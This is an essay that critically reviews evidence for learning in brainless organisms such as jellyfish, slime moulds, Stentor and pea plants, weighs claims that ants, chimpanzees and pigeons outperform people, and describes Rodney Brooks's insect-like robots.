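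The box jellyfish judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. This works badly in murky water, because a nearby root looks as faint as a distant one. Bielecki and colleagues (2023), in *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*, tested whether the animals could correct for this. They put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on its wall that looked like distant roots. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that, in a session of about seven minutes, 12 jellyfish increased their average distance from the wall from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. They also made about four times as many quick turns away from the wall, according to Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain*.

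Tiredness would hardly explain why the jellyfish turned away more often, though it might explain why they hit the wall less. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* (2023) describes two other tanks the team tested. In a plain grey tank, the jellyfish kept hitting the wall throughout the session, so collisions alone were not enough to change their behaviour. In a tank with black stripes, they almost never hit the wall and did not turn away more often over time. They did drift slightly further from the wall, however, so the change in collisions and turns is better evidence of learning than the extra distance in the grey-striped tank, some of which may have had another cause.

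The researchers then cut off single rhopalia and placed them in front of a screen. A rhopalium also sets the rhythm of swimming, and it sends a burst of rapid signals when the animal dodges something. Before training, the isolated rhopalia produced these bursts for dark bars but not for grey ones. After five training sessions that paired the bars with a weak electric pulse, they produced the bursts for grey bars too. Training did not change the response when the pulses and bars did not coincide, so the electricity was not simply making the rhopalia more excitable.

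The two experiments test slightly different abilities. In the tank, the animal's own swimming caused the collision. Psychologists call learning from the results of one's own actions operant conditioning. Ken Cheng, an expert on animal behaviour, wrote in *Associative learning* (2023) that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it before in the jellyfish's wider group, which includes corals and sea anemones. An isolated rhopalium cannot swim, so nothing it did caused the pulse, which makes the second experiment more like Pavlov's.

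The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that the sample was small and the animals' performance varied a lot, and that a larger experiment might convince him. In Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain*, the neuroscientist Catharine Rankin asked whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes if they no longer ran into anything. Nobody knows how long the memory lasts. The team compared the jellyfish with flies and mice, which also need only a few attempts to learn some things. That comparison means little without a common task, especially since the jellyfish dodges roots every day.

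It is also debatable whether this is learning "without a brain". The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) calls the rhopalia "brain-like structures", and Bielecki suggests in Nautilus' *How to Learn Without a Brain* that the word "brain" may need a new definition. The learning seems to happen inside a compact cluster of neurons, so the experiment shows how small a learning centre can be, not that an animal can learn this without one.

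### A slime mould gets used to quinine

*Physarum*, the slime mould used in the maze experiments, has no neurons. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made the cell cross a jelly bridge each day to reach its food. The jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that slows the slime mould down. Over five days, the cell gradually stopped avoiding the quinine.

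Cells trained on quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. *Thoughts from the forest floor* concludes that this rules out fatigue and a general dulling of the senses, either of which would have stopped the cells from avoiding other repellents as well.

The experiment doesn't rule out a chemical explanation, though. If the cell absorbs some quinine on each crossing, and quinine inside the cell makes it react less to quinine outside, it would tolerate quinine and still avoid caffeine, as observed.

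Something like this seems to happen with salt, which the slime mould also avoids. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) trained cells on salt for six days, during which the cells absorbed more and more sodium. The cells then dried out and lay dormant for a month, but they kept the sodium and still tolerated salt when they revived. When the researchers made untrained cells absorb sodium for two hours, those cells behaved as if they had been trained. They called the absorbed sodium a "circulating memory". Since fused cells share their fluid, it would also explain why a trained cell can pass on its tolerance by fusing with another, as *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports.

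The cell's weaker response to the repellent fits the usual definition of habituation, which is based only on behaviour. But a heavy coffee drinker also becomes less sensitive to caffeine, and we call that tolerance. Memories in a brain are chemical changes too, but a brain does not remember a substance by storing some of it. A memory that consists of the repellent itself can work only for things the cell can absorb, so it could not help the cell get used to a noise.

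The absorbed repellent may not fully explain the habituation. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* repeated the quinine result, with habituation after four days. During training, the cell's tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh, and disrupting the network afterwards affected the trained behaviour. If only the quinine inside the cell mattered, disrupting the network should have made no difference. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* also holds that researchers have not yet explored the mechanism adequately.

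### Stentor ignores a tap

*Stentor* is a better test of learning because it can be disturbed with a tap, which leaves no chemical behind for a cell to store. It is a trumpet-shaped single cell, about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. When disturbed, it quickly contracts into a ball. It cannot feed while contracted, so it does better if it ignores harmless disturbances.

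In 1906, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how the single-celled *Stentor roeselii* responded when he released an irritating powder near it. The cell first bent away. If the powder kept coming, it reversed the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go of its anchor and swam off. Later researchers could not reproduce the result and dismissed it, but they had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which is more inclined to swim away. More recently, a team led by Jeremy Gunawardena of Harvard Medical School tested the original species and again found a hierarchy of responses.

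A fixed order of responses does not show learning, because the cell might go through the same steps every time. The evidence for learning in *S. coeruleus* is habituation. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes a device that jolted the cells once a minute until they stopped contracting. A habituated cell still contracts when the jolt is stronger, so it has not lost the ability to contract.

Habituation needs only a simple mechanism, such as a store that each tap adds to and that drains between taps. Suppose each tap adds 0.5 to the store, and half of the contents drain away every minute. If x is the amount in the store when the next tap comes, let the chance that the cell contracts be 1/(1 + x).

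| Tap | x, tap every minute | Chance of contracting | x, tap every two minutes | Chance of contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.13 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 73% | 0.16 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 70% | 0.16 | 86% |

Frequent taps produce more habituation, as they often do in animals. After a long rest the store is empty, so the cell should respond to a second series of taps exactly as it did to the first. After some hours of rest, real *Stentor* cells contract nearly as readily as they did at first, but they then habituate faster.

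*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a Harvard study, examines this faster relearning, called potentiation. The researchers gave cells two series of 60 taps, varying the time between taps from one to three minutes and the rest between series from one to five hours, and recorded 100 cells in each of 12 combinations. The results suggest that the cell has at least two stores, and that a slower one keeps a trace after the faster one has emptied. A single leaky store can't produce potentiation, which is also hard to explain as fatigue because the cells had largely recovered before the second series.

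Rajan, Albright and colleagues looked for the molecules involved in this learning (*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, 2026). Extra calcium in the water improved learning. A drug that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons also use in learning, slowed and weakened habituation. The researchers think the cell makes its touch receptors less sensitive by attaching chemical tags to them. When a habituated cell divided, its daughter cells could inherit the habituation.

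According to UCSF, neurons use molecules similar to those in *Stentor*, and Wallace Marshall, who led the work, suggests that brain cells may have inherited the mechanism from single cells. But drugs that stop cells from making new proteins, which usually impair memory in animals, made *Stentor* habituate faster and for longer. The cell apparently needs new proteins to forget. So although *Stentor* has some of the same kinds of molecules as neurons, it uses them in a less brain-like way.

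### Can a single cell learn an association?

Habituation involves only one kind of event. Learning to associate two is harder to demonstrate, and most early claims that single cells could do it did not hold up. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* lists several of these claims. In one experiment, *Stentor* contracted in response to light after the researcher had paired light with electric shocks, but nobody had checked whether shocks alone would have the same effect. In another, the single-celled *Paramecium* gathered around a wire that had carried bacteria, its food, but there were still more bacteria near the wire than elsewhere. The cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman told The Scientist, in *Can Single Cells Learn?*, that people accepted criticism of the *Paramecium* work because they were already inclined to assume that single cells could not learn.

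Some later results are harder to dismiss. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes an experiment in which single cells reacted to a tone that had been paired with a shock. They did so for at least 24 hours, stopped when the tone was repeatedly played without the shock, and could then relearn the association. Other experiments with shock or heat found no association. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* cautions that a *Paramecium* experiment with vibration and shock did not rule out sensitisation, in which a shock temporarily makes the cell react more strongly to everything. The same paper argues that a single cell could in principle learn associations, because chemical reactions can carry out any computation that a neural network can. That seems right, but it does not show that any particular cell does so.

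The most direct recent test is *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 preprint by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman. They gave *Stentor* a weak tap, which makes few cells contract, then a strong tap one second later. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about as long as a cell takes to stretch out again. Early in training, more and more cells contracted at the weak tap, before the strong one. Later the response faded, presumably because the cells were also getting used to the taps.

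Fatigue can't explain the rise, and neither can repetition of the weak tap, because the rise did not appear when the researchers gave only weak taps. Sensitisation is harder to exclude, because a series of strong taps might leave a cell readier to contract at any stimulus. The best check is to give the same numbers of weak and strong taps at unrelated times. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*, a Russian account of the work, reports that learning was weaker when the strong tap came too long after the weak one. An association would produce that pattern. Sensitisation would not obviously do so, although it could also fade with time. The result is promising, but one experiment on one species is limited evidence after so many false starts.

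Amoebae provide similar evidence. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* paired an electric field with a chemical that attracts *Amoeba proteus*. Afterwards, the field alone affected where the amoebae crawled, for 44 minutes on average. The abstract describes this movement only as "consistent with associative conditioned behavior", but the biologist Nicholas Money, in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (2026), treats it as the kind of learning that Pavlov found in dogs. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, studied whether amoebae also adjust their movement to events that recur at regular times. That would be a different ability from connecting a signal with food, because it might require only an internal rhythm that synchronizes with the events.

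### Human cells outside the brain

People remember more when they spread their studying over several sessions than when they cram. Kukushkin, Carney, Tabassum and Carew (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for the same effect in cells grown in a dish, including kidney cells. They gave the cells a gene that makes them glow when a protein called CREB switches on certain genes. CREB also helps neurons form lasting memories.

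Instead of lessons, the cells received pulses of a chemical that sets off this process. Four three-minute pulses with gaps between them made the cells glow more strongly and for longer than one twelve-minute pulse. The total exposure was the same, so dose can't explain the difference. Fatigue isn't a plausible explanation either, because the response grew. The advantage of spacing disappeared when the researchers blocked either CREB or the enzyme ERK, which is also involved in memory formation.

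The kidney cells' response is certainly chemical, and the experiment was not meant to show otherwise. It suggests that part of the spacing effect comes from reactions inside individual cells and doesn't require a circuit of neurons. But the kidney cells had nothing to learn about and no behaviour to change. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* infers that memory is not specific to neurons. That is reasonable if "memory" means a lasting trace of the timing of past events, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a kidney cell remembers anything in the everyday sense.

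Engineers may be able to build memory traces with very few parts. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes minimal genetic circuits for habituation and for the spacing effect. If a few genes are enough, finding these effects in a cell is weak evidence that the cell has other mental abilities.

### The pea experiment

Plants have no neurons either, and the best-known claim that they can learn associations comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), by Monica Gagliano and colleagues. They grew pea seedlings in the stem of a Y-shaped tube, so that each seedling would grow into one arm or the other. For three days, a fan blew down one arm before a light came on, from the same arm for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. The researchers then tested the seedlings with the fan alone.

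Most of the seedlings grew towards where the fan's position indicated the light would appear. This meant growing towards the wind in the first group and away from it in the second, so a fixed response to wind could not explain both results. Untrained seedlings grew towards where they had last received light. The training worked only during the plants' usual daytime.

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and did not find the effect. Markel also made sure that whoever scored the plants did not know which training each had received. It can be unclear which way a seedling is growing, and a hopeful observer might settle doubtful cases in favour of learning.

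Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's set-up was unsuitable for testing associative learning. The two sides disagreed partly about whether the light reliably attracted the seedlings. If it didn't, it could not serve as a reward, just as Pavlov could not have trained a dog with food it did not want. That would make Markel's failure less informative, but it wouldn't add to the evidence that peas can learn. The claim remains unconfirmed until an independent laboratory reproduces the original result with blind scoring.

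The pea dispute is part of an older one about vocabulary. In 2007, Amedeo Alpi and 35 other biologists objected to the new field of "plant neurobiology" in *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* They pointed out that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains, and argued that analogies with these had not improved anyone's understanding of plants. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas replied that metaphors can be useful in science because they suggest new experiments. Both sides could be right, since a metaphor can lead to a good experiment and still be a poor description of the result. Lincoln Taiz and colleagues later argued in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019) that plants are not conscious. Whether plants learn is a separate question, because an organism might learn without being aware of anything.

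### What the word "cognition" changes

Basal cognition research has a precedent in Jennings. His contemporary, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, explained much of the behaviour of simple organisms as forced movement towards or away from light, chemicals and electric currents. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts that Jennings instead thought animals had built on mechanisms already present in simpler organisms. Jennings also remarked that if an amoeba were as big as a dog, people would readily credit it with hunger and desire. He may have been right, but people also readily credit cars and computers with moods, so their readiness to see desire in an amoeba is weak evidence that it has any.

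The programme is useful even to people who dislike its vocabulary. Nobody would have looked for potentiation in *Stentor* without first taking seriously the idea that a single cell might habituate as animals do. Its critics have a stronger case when they object to using the same word for very different achievements. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* applies "learn" to bacteria that adapt to past conditions. Others apply it to a person learning French, but the bacteria's adaptation is not evidence about how a person does that.

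The evidence is strongest for habituation in *Stentor*. Several laboratories have found it, and the cells still respond to stronger taps, which rules out exhaustion. Habituation in *Physarum* is also well supported as a change in behaviour, but it may be closer to drug tolerance than to learning in an animal. There is good evidence that box jellyfish, which have a small, decentralised nervous system, can learn by association, though tests on more animals would strengthen it. Associative learning in single cells is still contested, and the best-known attempt to replicate the main result in plants failed.

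As with path-finding, calling the behaviour cognition makes no difference to the claim about the task, but the experimental controls do. If *Stentor* really connects a weak tap with a strong one, then connecting two events does not require neurons. If it has only become more responsive to taps, the experiment does not show this, even if the response is called cognition. In either case, none of these organisms learns anything better than people do.

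The word "cognition" matters more when someone uses these cases to support the generality claim. Applying it to both cells and people does not show that their abilities differ only in degree. *Stentor* learns whether to contract, and the jellyfish learns how dark a root must look before it turns away. In both cases, experience adjusts a response the organism already had. A person can learn to do something that none of their ancestors ever did, such as reading a railway timetable, and no experiment on these organisms has tested for anything comparable.

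## When animals outperform people

The argument about machines starts from the claim that some systems outperform people while working differently from a human brain, but none of the organisms in the experiments described so far did its task better than people can. Newspapers have reported several cases of animals doing so, though in each experiment the people had a handicap that was not apparent from the headlines. Ants beat humans at moving an awkward load, a chimpanzee outscored university students in a memory test, and pigeons did better than people at a famous probability puzzle.

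### The piano movers' puzzle

Hardly any animals except ants and people work together to carry things much larger than themselves. Because both do, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) could give them the same puzzle in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits, a kind of task roboticists call the piano movers' problem. The load gets through only after a particular series of turns, some of them roundabout. Pushing the long end of the T straight into the first slit fails, although it looks like the right move.

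The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), they tried the puzzle alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The mazes differed in size but had the same proportions. The people volunteered because the researchers asked them to, and probably because they liked the idea of a competition. To motivate the ants, the researchers left the ants' load in a bag of cat food overnight, so the ants mistook it for food and tried to carry it to their nest, which lay beyond the second slit.

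Ants that carry something together coordinate mainly by feeling how it moves. To put people in a similar position, the researchers told some groups not to talk or gesture, and hid their faces with surgical masks and sunglasses. People held the load by handles that measured how hard each person pulled.

Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, read these approximate success rates off the paper's chart:

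| Solver | Success |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | All solved it, given enough attempts |
| Single people | About 60% solved it within 12 attempts |
| Groups of people who could not communicate | About 17% solved it within 12 attempts |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75% solved it within 12 attempts |

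The ants' figures include successes after any number of attempts, while the people's include only those within 12, so the large ant groups' perfect record does not mean that they outperformed the people.

Dreyer and colleagues found that people outperformed ants on average in the piano movers puzzle, with a small overlap in which the best ant solvers did better than the worst human ones. According to Giancotti, even the silent human groups mostly did better than the ants. The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* nevertheless reported that groups of ants "defeated" groups of people. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) also announced a victory for the ants, but in the same article Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, says that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants does. The real contrast was in the effect of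 group size, since ants did better in larger groups, while people who could not communicate did worse in groups than alone.

### How 80 ants keep to a direction

A single ant is nearly hopeless at this puzzle, so it is surprising that 80 of them always solve it in the end. The explanation starts with a rule that Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015), in *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, worked out by filming ants as they carried ring-shaped pieces of food:

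1. An ant walking about freely knows which way the nest is. When she takes hold of the load, she pulls in that direction.
2. She steers for about ten seconds. Then she loses her bearings, probably because the load gets in the way of her antennae.
3. From then on she follows. If she is at the front, she tends to pull the way the load is already going. If she is at the back, she tends to lift, which reduces friction.
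4. Eventually she lets go, and another ant who knows the way takes hold and steers in turn.

On average, only about one ant steers at any moment, while the others supply the force. They need no signal from her because they can feel the load change direction. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* used a robot in place of a newly arrived ant to pull the load towards the nest. The robot had to pull about as hard as two or three ants to reverse the load's direction.

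Dreyer and colleagues used the same rule in a computer simulation of the T puzzle, but made ants in larger groups follow the load's motion more strongly. The simulated groups performed much like the real ones, although no simulated ant had information about the shape of the load or the width of the slits.

A large group of ants is harder to divert than a small one. Suppose each ant has a 30% chance of pulling the wrong way at a given moment, independently of the others. In a group of seven, more than half will pull the wrong way about 13% of the time. In a group of 80, that will happen less than once in 10,000 times. Real ants aren't independent, because they copy the motion of the load, and this makes a large group even steadier.

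Gelblum and colleagues compare the carriers to the atoms in a magnet. Each atom tends to line up with the others, while heat shakes it out of line, so most atoms stay aligned only below a critical temperature. For the ants, the equivalent of temperature is individuality, a measure of how readily an ant ignores the pull of the group. Every ant feels the combined pull of all the others through the load, so the critical value rises in proportion to group size. A group of 14 can stay aligned with about twice as much individuality per ant as a group of seven. Since the ants' individuality stays the same whatever they are carrying, large groups move steadily while small ones wander.

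This steadiness works as a short-term memory. By the time the load hits a wall, the ant that set its course may have stopped steering or let go, but the others are still pulling the same way. The load therefore slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues liken this to the right-hand rule for mazes, in which a person walks with one hand always on the wall. The ants' load also leaves the wall now and then and hits it somewhere else, which keeps the ants from circling forever. Small groups change direction too often for this to work, and they get stuck in dead ends.

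The group of ants can fairly be said to have a memory, because what it does now depends on what it did earlier, even after the ants responsible have forgotten. But the group remembers only a direction, whereas a person would also remember that the T-shaped object failed to fit through a slit a minute ago.

### Where the group fails, and where single ants help

Persistence helps ants with the T puzzle, at least in groups of about 80, but it can be a handicap in other tasks. In an earlier experiment, Gelblum and colleagues placed a U-shaped barrier in front of ants carrying a ring, so that they had to back up 5 centimetres to get round it. Groups carrying a ring of 1-centimetre radius succeeded, but groups carrying a 4-centimetre ring, which has room for over 100 ants, failed because newcomers who knew the way could no longer turn the load. There were only 11 trials, but the model had predicted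 the result.

Working in larger groups doesn't always help ants with other tasks either. In experiments by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, described in National Geographic, colonies of *Temnothorax* ants were better than single ants at choosing between two similar new nest sites. When one site was clearly better, single ants chose it more reliably than colonies did.

The group's performance also depends on what individual ants find out. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues scattered small cubes over a board and let ants carry a ring across it to their nest. They compared the ants with a simulated ring that rolled towards the nest with random jolts. The simulated ring did as well as the ants when there were few cubes, but the ants did better when there were enough cubes to form dead ends.

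The ants did better because those that weren't carrying anything wandered up to about 10 centimetres from the load, through gaps too small for it to pass. When one of these ants took hold, she pulled towards the route she had taken. When the researchers let the simulated ring sense ways round obstacles within the same distance, it did almost as well as the ants. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman describes two sources of cognition, one in the single ant's brain and the other in interactions between ants.

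### Why silence hurt the people

People in the silent groups behaved a little like ants. The handles showed that a few people who pulled first set the direction, and the rest soon followed. Unlike the ants, each person had some idea of how to solve the puzzle, and these ideas differed. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people pulled the way they expected others to pull, even if they thought another way was better. That favoured the most obvious move, which in this puzzle was usually wrong. In a column in the Taipei Times (2025), Feinerman says that this happens even when 80% of the group know the right answer. People in a large group may also have been unable to see much of the maze.

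Groups that could talk often discussed the puzzle for tens of seconds before moving anything. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they did about as well as their average member would have done alone. Talking apparently did not help them work out which member to follow.

The ban on talking gave both species the same means of communication, but people lost much more by it. Crazy ants can normally also communicate by scent, but Feinerman explained to Nautilus that they could use it only to signal roughly where the door or the nest was, which they already knew, and not that the load had to turn to fit. People could have said this in words. Silencing them makes sense for testing how well groups of different sizes coordinate by pulling, but a test of whether ants or people are better at moving the load should let people talk. The groups that did talk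 had the highest success rate of all the human solvers, though they were also the slowest.

### Ayumu's memory for numerals

The chimpanzee Ayumu became famous in 2007 for a test designed by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appear at random places on a touch screen. After 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to explore the screen, white squares cover the numerals, and the player has to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu got about 79% of the trials right, and none of nine university students came close. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu had something like photographic memory, which occasionally occurs in young children and fades as they grow up.

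The students had had almost no practice. The chimpanzees had trained on an untimed version of the test, doing about 200 trials a day, five or six days a week, or more than 50,000 a year. Even so, Ayumu was the only one of the six chimpanzees to reach this level. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised the timed test and matched Ayumu's accuracy.

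Two practised people matched Ayumu on five numerals. That is enough to refute the idea that he had a kind of memory beyond human reach, but it doesn't show how much practice most people would need. In some later reports, chimpanzees got 80% of trials right with eight numerals at the same speed. Practised people would have to take that test too before anyone could conclude that the two species perform equally well.

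Equal practice is hard to define here because the students had been reading numerals since childhood, whereas the chimpanzees had to learn them from scratch. A test like this also measures more than memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees made more mistakes with longer sequences even when the numerals stayed visible, so some of their mistakes came from trouble putting the numerals in order. Likewise, some of the students' mistakes may have come from taking in the display too slowly, and practice could make them faster at this without changing their memory.

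Even if Ayumu had won under perfectly fair conditions, the result would have done little to support the task claim. Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, and their brains are very much like ours, so a win would have shown that a somewhat different brain can do better at one task, not that a system can do better without being brain-like.

### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens one of the other two doors that has nothing behind it. The player can then stay with the first choice or switch to the remaining closed door.

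Switching doors wins 2/3 of the time and staying wins 1/3, although most people think switching makes no difference. In 300 games, the first choice is right about 100 times, and switching then loses. In the other 200 or so, the first choice is wrong and the host has to open the only other empty door, so the prize is behind the remaining door and switching wins.

In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) tested pigeons on the Monty Hall problem, using three lighted keys as doors and grain as the prize. When a bird pecked a key, one of the other two went dark, and the bird could peck the same key again or switch. Live Science's *Pigeons Beat Humans at Solving 'Monty Hall' Problem* reports that six pigeons switched about 36% of the time on the first day and about 96% on the thirtieth. Twelve students played a similar game 200 times each without settling on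 the best strategy, which is to switch every time.

According to National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma*, the students switched about two times in three. Psychologists call this probability matching: people choose an option about as often as it wins, when they would do better to choose the likelier winner every time. If a player switches in a fraction s of the games, the expected share of wins is

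s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3 = (1 + s)/3

| How often the player switches | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| 36% (pigeons, day 1) | 45% |
| 67% (students, roughly) | 56% |
| 96% (pigeons, day 30) | 65% |
| 100% | 67% |

So the trained pigeons could expect about ten more wins in 100 games than the students, an advantage that a player would not easily notice during the game. In a later experiment in which switching won 90% of the time, all the college students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch almost every time. The students may therefore have struggled in the standard game partly because they had trouble telling how good each option was.

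The pigeons haven't always done better than people, either. In one later experiment they ended up switching only slightly more often than people did, and in another the students started switching on most trials much sooner than the birds. The original comparison was also small, since only six of the 12 students played the standard version of the game. Of the three cases in which animals seemed to outperform people, this is still the most likely to be real, but the results need to be more consistent.

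*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 18 years of research and finds reasons why people choose poorly at every stage of the problem. Any one of these reasons is enough to lead to the wrong choice. National Geographic reports that eighth graders are more likely than university students to work out that switching is the better choice, and concludes that pigeons succeed because they don't overthink.

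Thinking can still help when the rules change. Suppose the host no longer knows where the prize is and opens one of the other two doors at random. In 300 games, the first choice is again wrong in about 200, but in about 100 of those the host reveals the prize by accident and the game is void. The first choice is right in about half of the remaining 200 games, so switching no longer helps. Someone who understood the original problem could work this out before playing a game, while a pigeon that had learned to switch because switching brought grain would need many more games to find out.

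### What a fair comparison requires

How fair a contest has to be depends on what it is meant to prove. If the claim is only that one competitor does a task better, the result is mostly what matters. A chess program still beats a grandmaster even if it has practised on far more games. But Matsuzawa suggested that a particular kind of memory was behind Ayumu's score. Testing that claim requires similar conditions for Ayumu and the people he is compared with, because otherwise the score may reflect a difference in conditions.

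Psychologists mostly discuss unfair tests as a reason why animals may look less intelligent than they are. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) discusses a hypothesis that differences in intelligence between species come mostly from the way researchers test them. After correcting for what each animal can sense, how it can move and how much it wants the reward, researchers might find that all vertebrates have comparable intellectual abilities. Zentall's evidence from pigeons fits the hypothesis, because the birds either show the ability being tested or have biases similar to those of humans. Even if the hypothesis is only partly right, comparisons between animals and people should make the same corrections for people.

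Practice is the easiest condition to correct. Silberberg and Kearns objected that the chimpanzees had trained before the researchers measured their final performance, while the people had not. Giving both the same number of trials would not fully solve this, since one side may start with useful experience that the other lacks. It is better to train both until they stop improving and then compare them.

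Equalizing information is harder, as the silent groups show. Limiting both sides to the same means of communication can handicap the side that normally relies on another. Researchers can run the test with and without this limit, as Dreyer and colleagues did, and report which question each result answers.

It may be impossible to motivate animals and people equally. The ants were carrying what they took for food, while the people were playing a game. In *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, chimpanzees worked for raisins or tiny pieces of apple in five to ten sessions a day of 50 to 90 trials each, or 250 to 900 trials a day. Few student volunteers would try equally hard on all of them. The presence of onlookers also affected the chimpanzees' performance. Nobody can say how large a food reward would match a student's wish to win, but researchers can check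 whether a bigger reward changes the outcome.

Finally, the task should not favour one side from the start. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends that puzzles for comparing individuals with groups should be natural, pressing and relevant to the animals' lives at every group size. Carrying a load home meets this standard very well for crazy ants. According to the Weizmann Institute, only about 1% of the roughly 15,000 ant species carry heavy loads together, so the people were competing with specialists. People also move furniture, but usually without having to stay silent and wear sunglasses.

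Even a fair task can give a misleading impression if people hear about it only because an animal did well. Trained pigeons can sort medical images into benign and malignant about as accurately as experienced pathologists. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes this as ordinary pattern recognition, to which pigeons are specially adapted. The many tasks at which pigeons do worse than pathologists, such as deciding how to treat a tumour, do not make headlines, so a list of animal victories does not show how often animals would win on tasks chosen at random.

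## Robots modelled on insects, and the limits of control without concepts

Ants can get a T-shaped load through a maze although none of them knows its shape. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building robots that likewise had no overall plan and no part controlling the rest. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he proposed that engineers first build complete creatures about as simple as insects, able to cope by themselves in an ordinary building, and then add one ability after another until the creatures reached human intelligence.

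Brooks proposed a route from insect-like skill to general intelligence, whereas people who cite simple organisms usually want to show only that some task doesn't require a brain. If Brooks's route exists, it would support the generality claim in a way that a list of separate skills cannot.

### The world as its own model

Earlier mobile robots had repeated a fixed cycle in which they sensed their surroundings, built a computer model of them, planned a route through the model and then moved. The best known was Shakey, which SRI, a research institute in California, built in the late 1960s. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks complains that such robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and specially prepared rooms. Most of the computing time went on perception and building the model. The model could also go wrong when the world changed.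 Stanford's Cart, for example, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

Brooks's solution was to do without a complete model. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model". A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door rather than rely on a stored description that may be out of date.

### One robot and one chair

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, lists them as avoiding objects, wandering about and exploring distant places. Each layer is a small network that runs all the time. A higher layer can replace a signal entering part of a lower layer with its own (suppression) or block a signal leaving that part (inhibition).

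Suppose Allen is in a room with one chair, and the engineers add the layers one at a time:

1. With only the avoid layer, Allen stays put until something comes near. Its sonar sends out pulses of sound, and each echo counts as a push away from whatever reflected it. If somebody slides the chair towards Allen, it rolls away.
2. The wander layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so. It treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from the sonar, and suppresses the avoid layer's own choice of direction with the result. Allen now roams the room and veers away from the chair.
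3. The explore layer looks for a distant open space, such as a doorway, and replaces the random heading with the direction of the doorway. If the chair diverts Allen, this layer registers how far the robot has strayed and corrects the heading.

A simplified example shows how the detour arises. The doorway attracts Allen with a constant strength of 1, and the chair, d metres away, repels it with a strength of 1/d². The chair is ahead of Allen, 45° to the right of the doorway.

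| Distance to the chair | Strength of the push | Resulting heading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.06 | 3° left of the doorway |
| 2 m | 0.25 | 12° left |
| 1 m | 1 | 68° left |

Allen adds up a pull and a push, and the sum happens to lead it round the chair, though it has no plan for doing so and no concept of a chair. The design is also sturdy, because if the explore layer breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting things.

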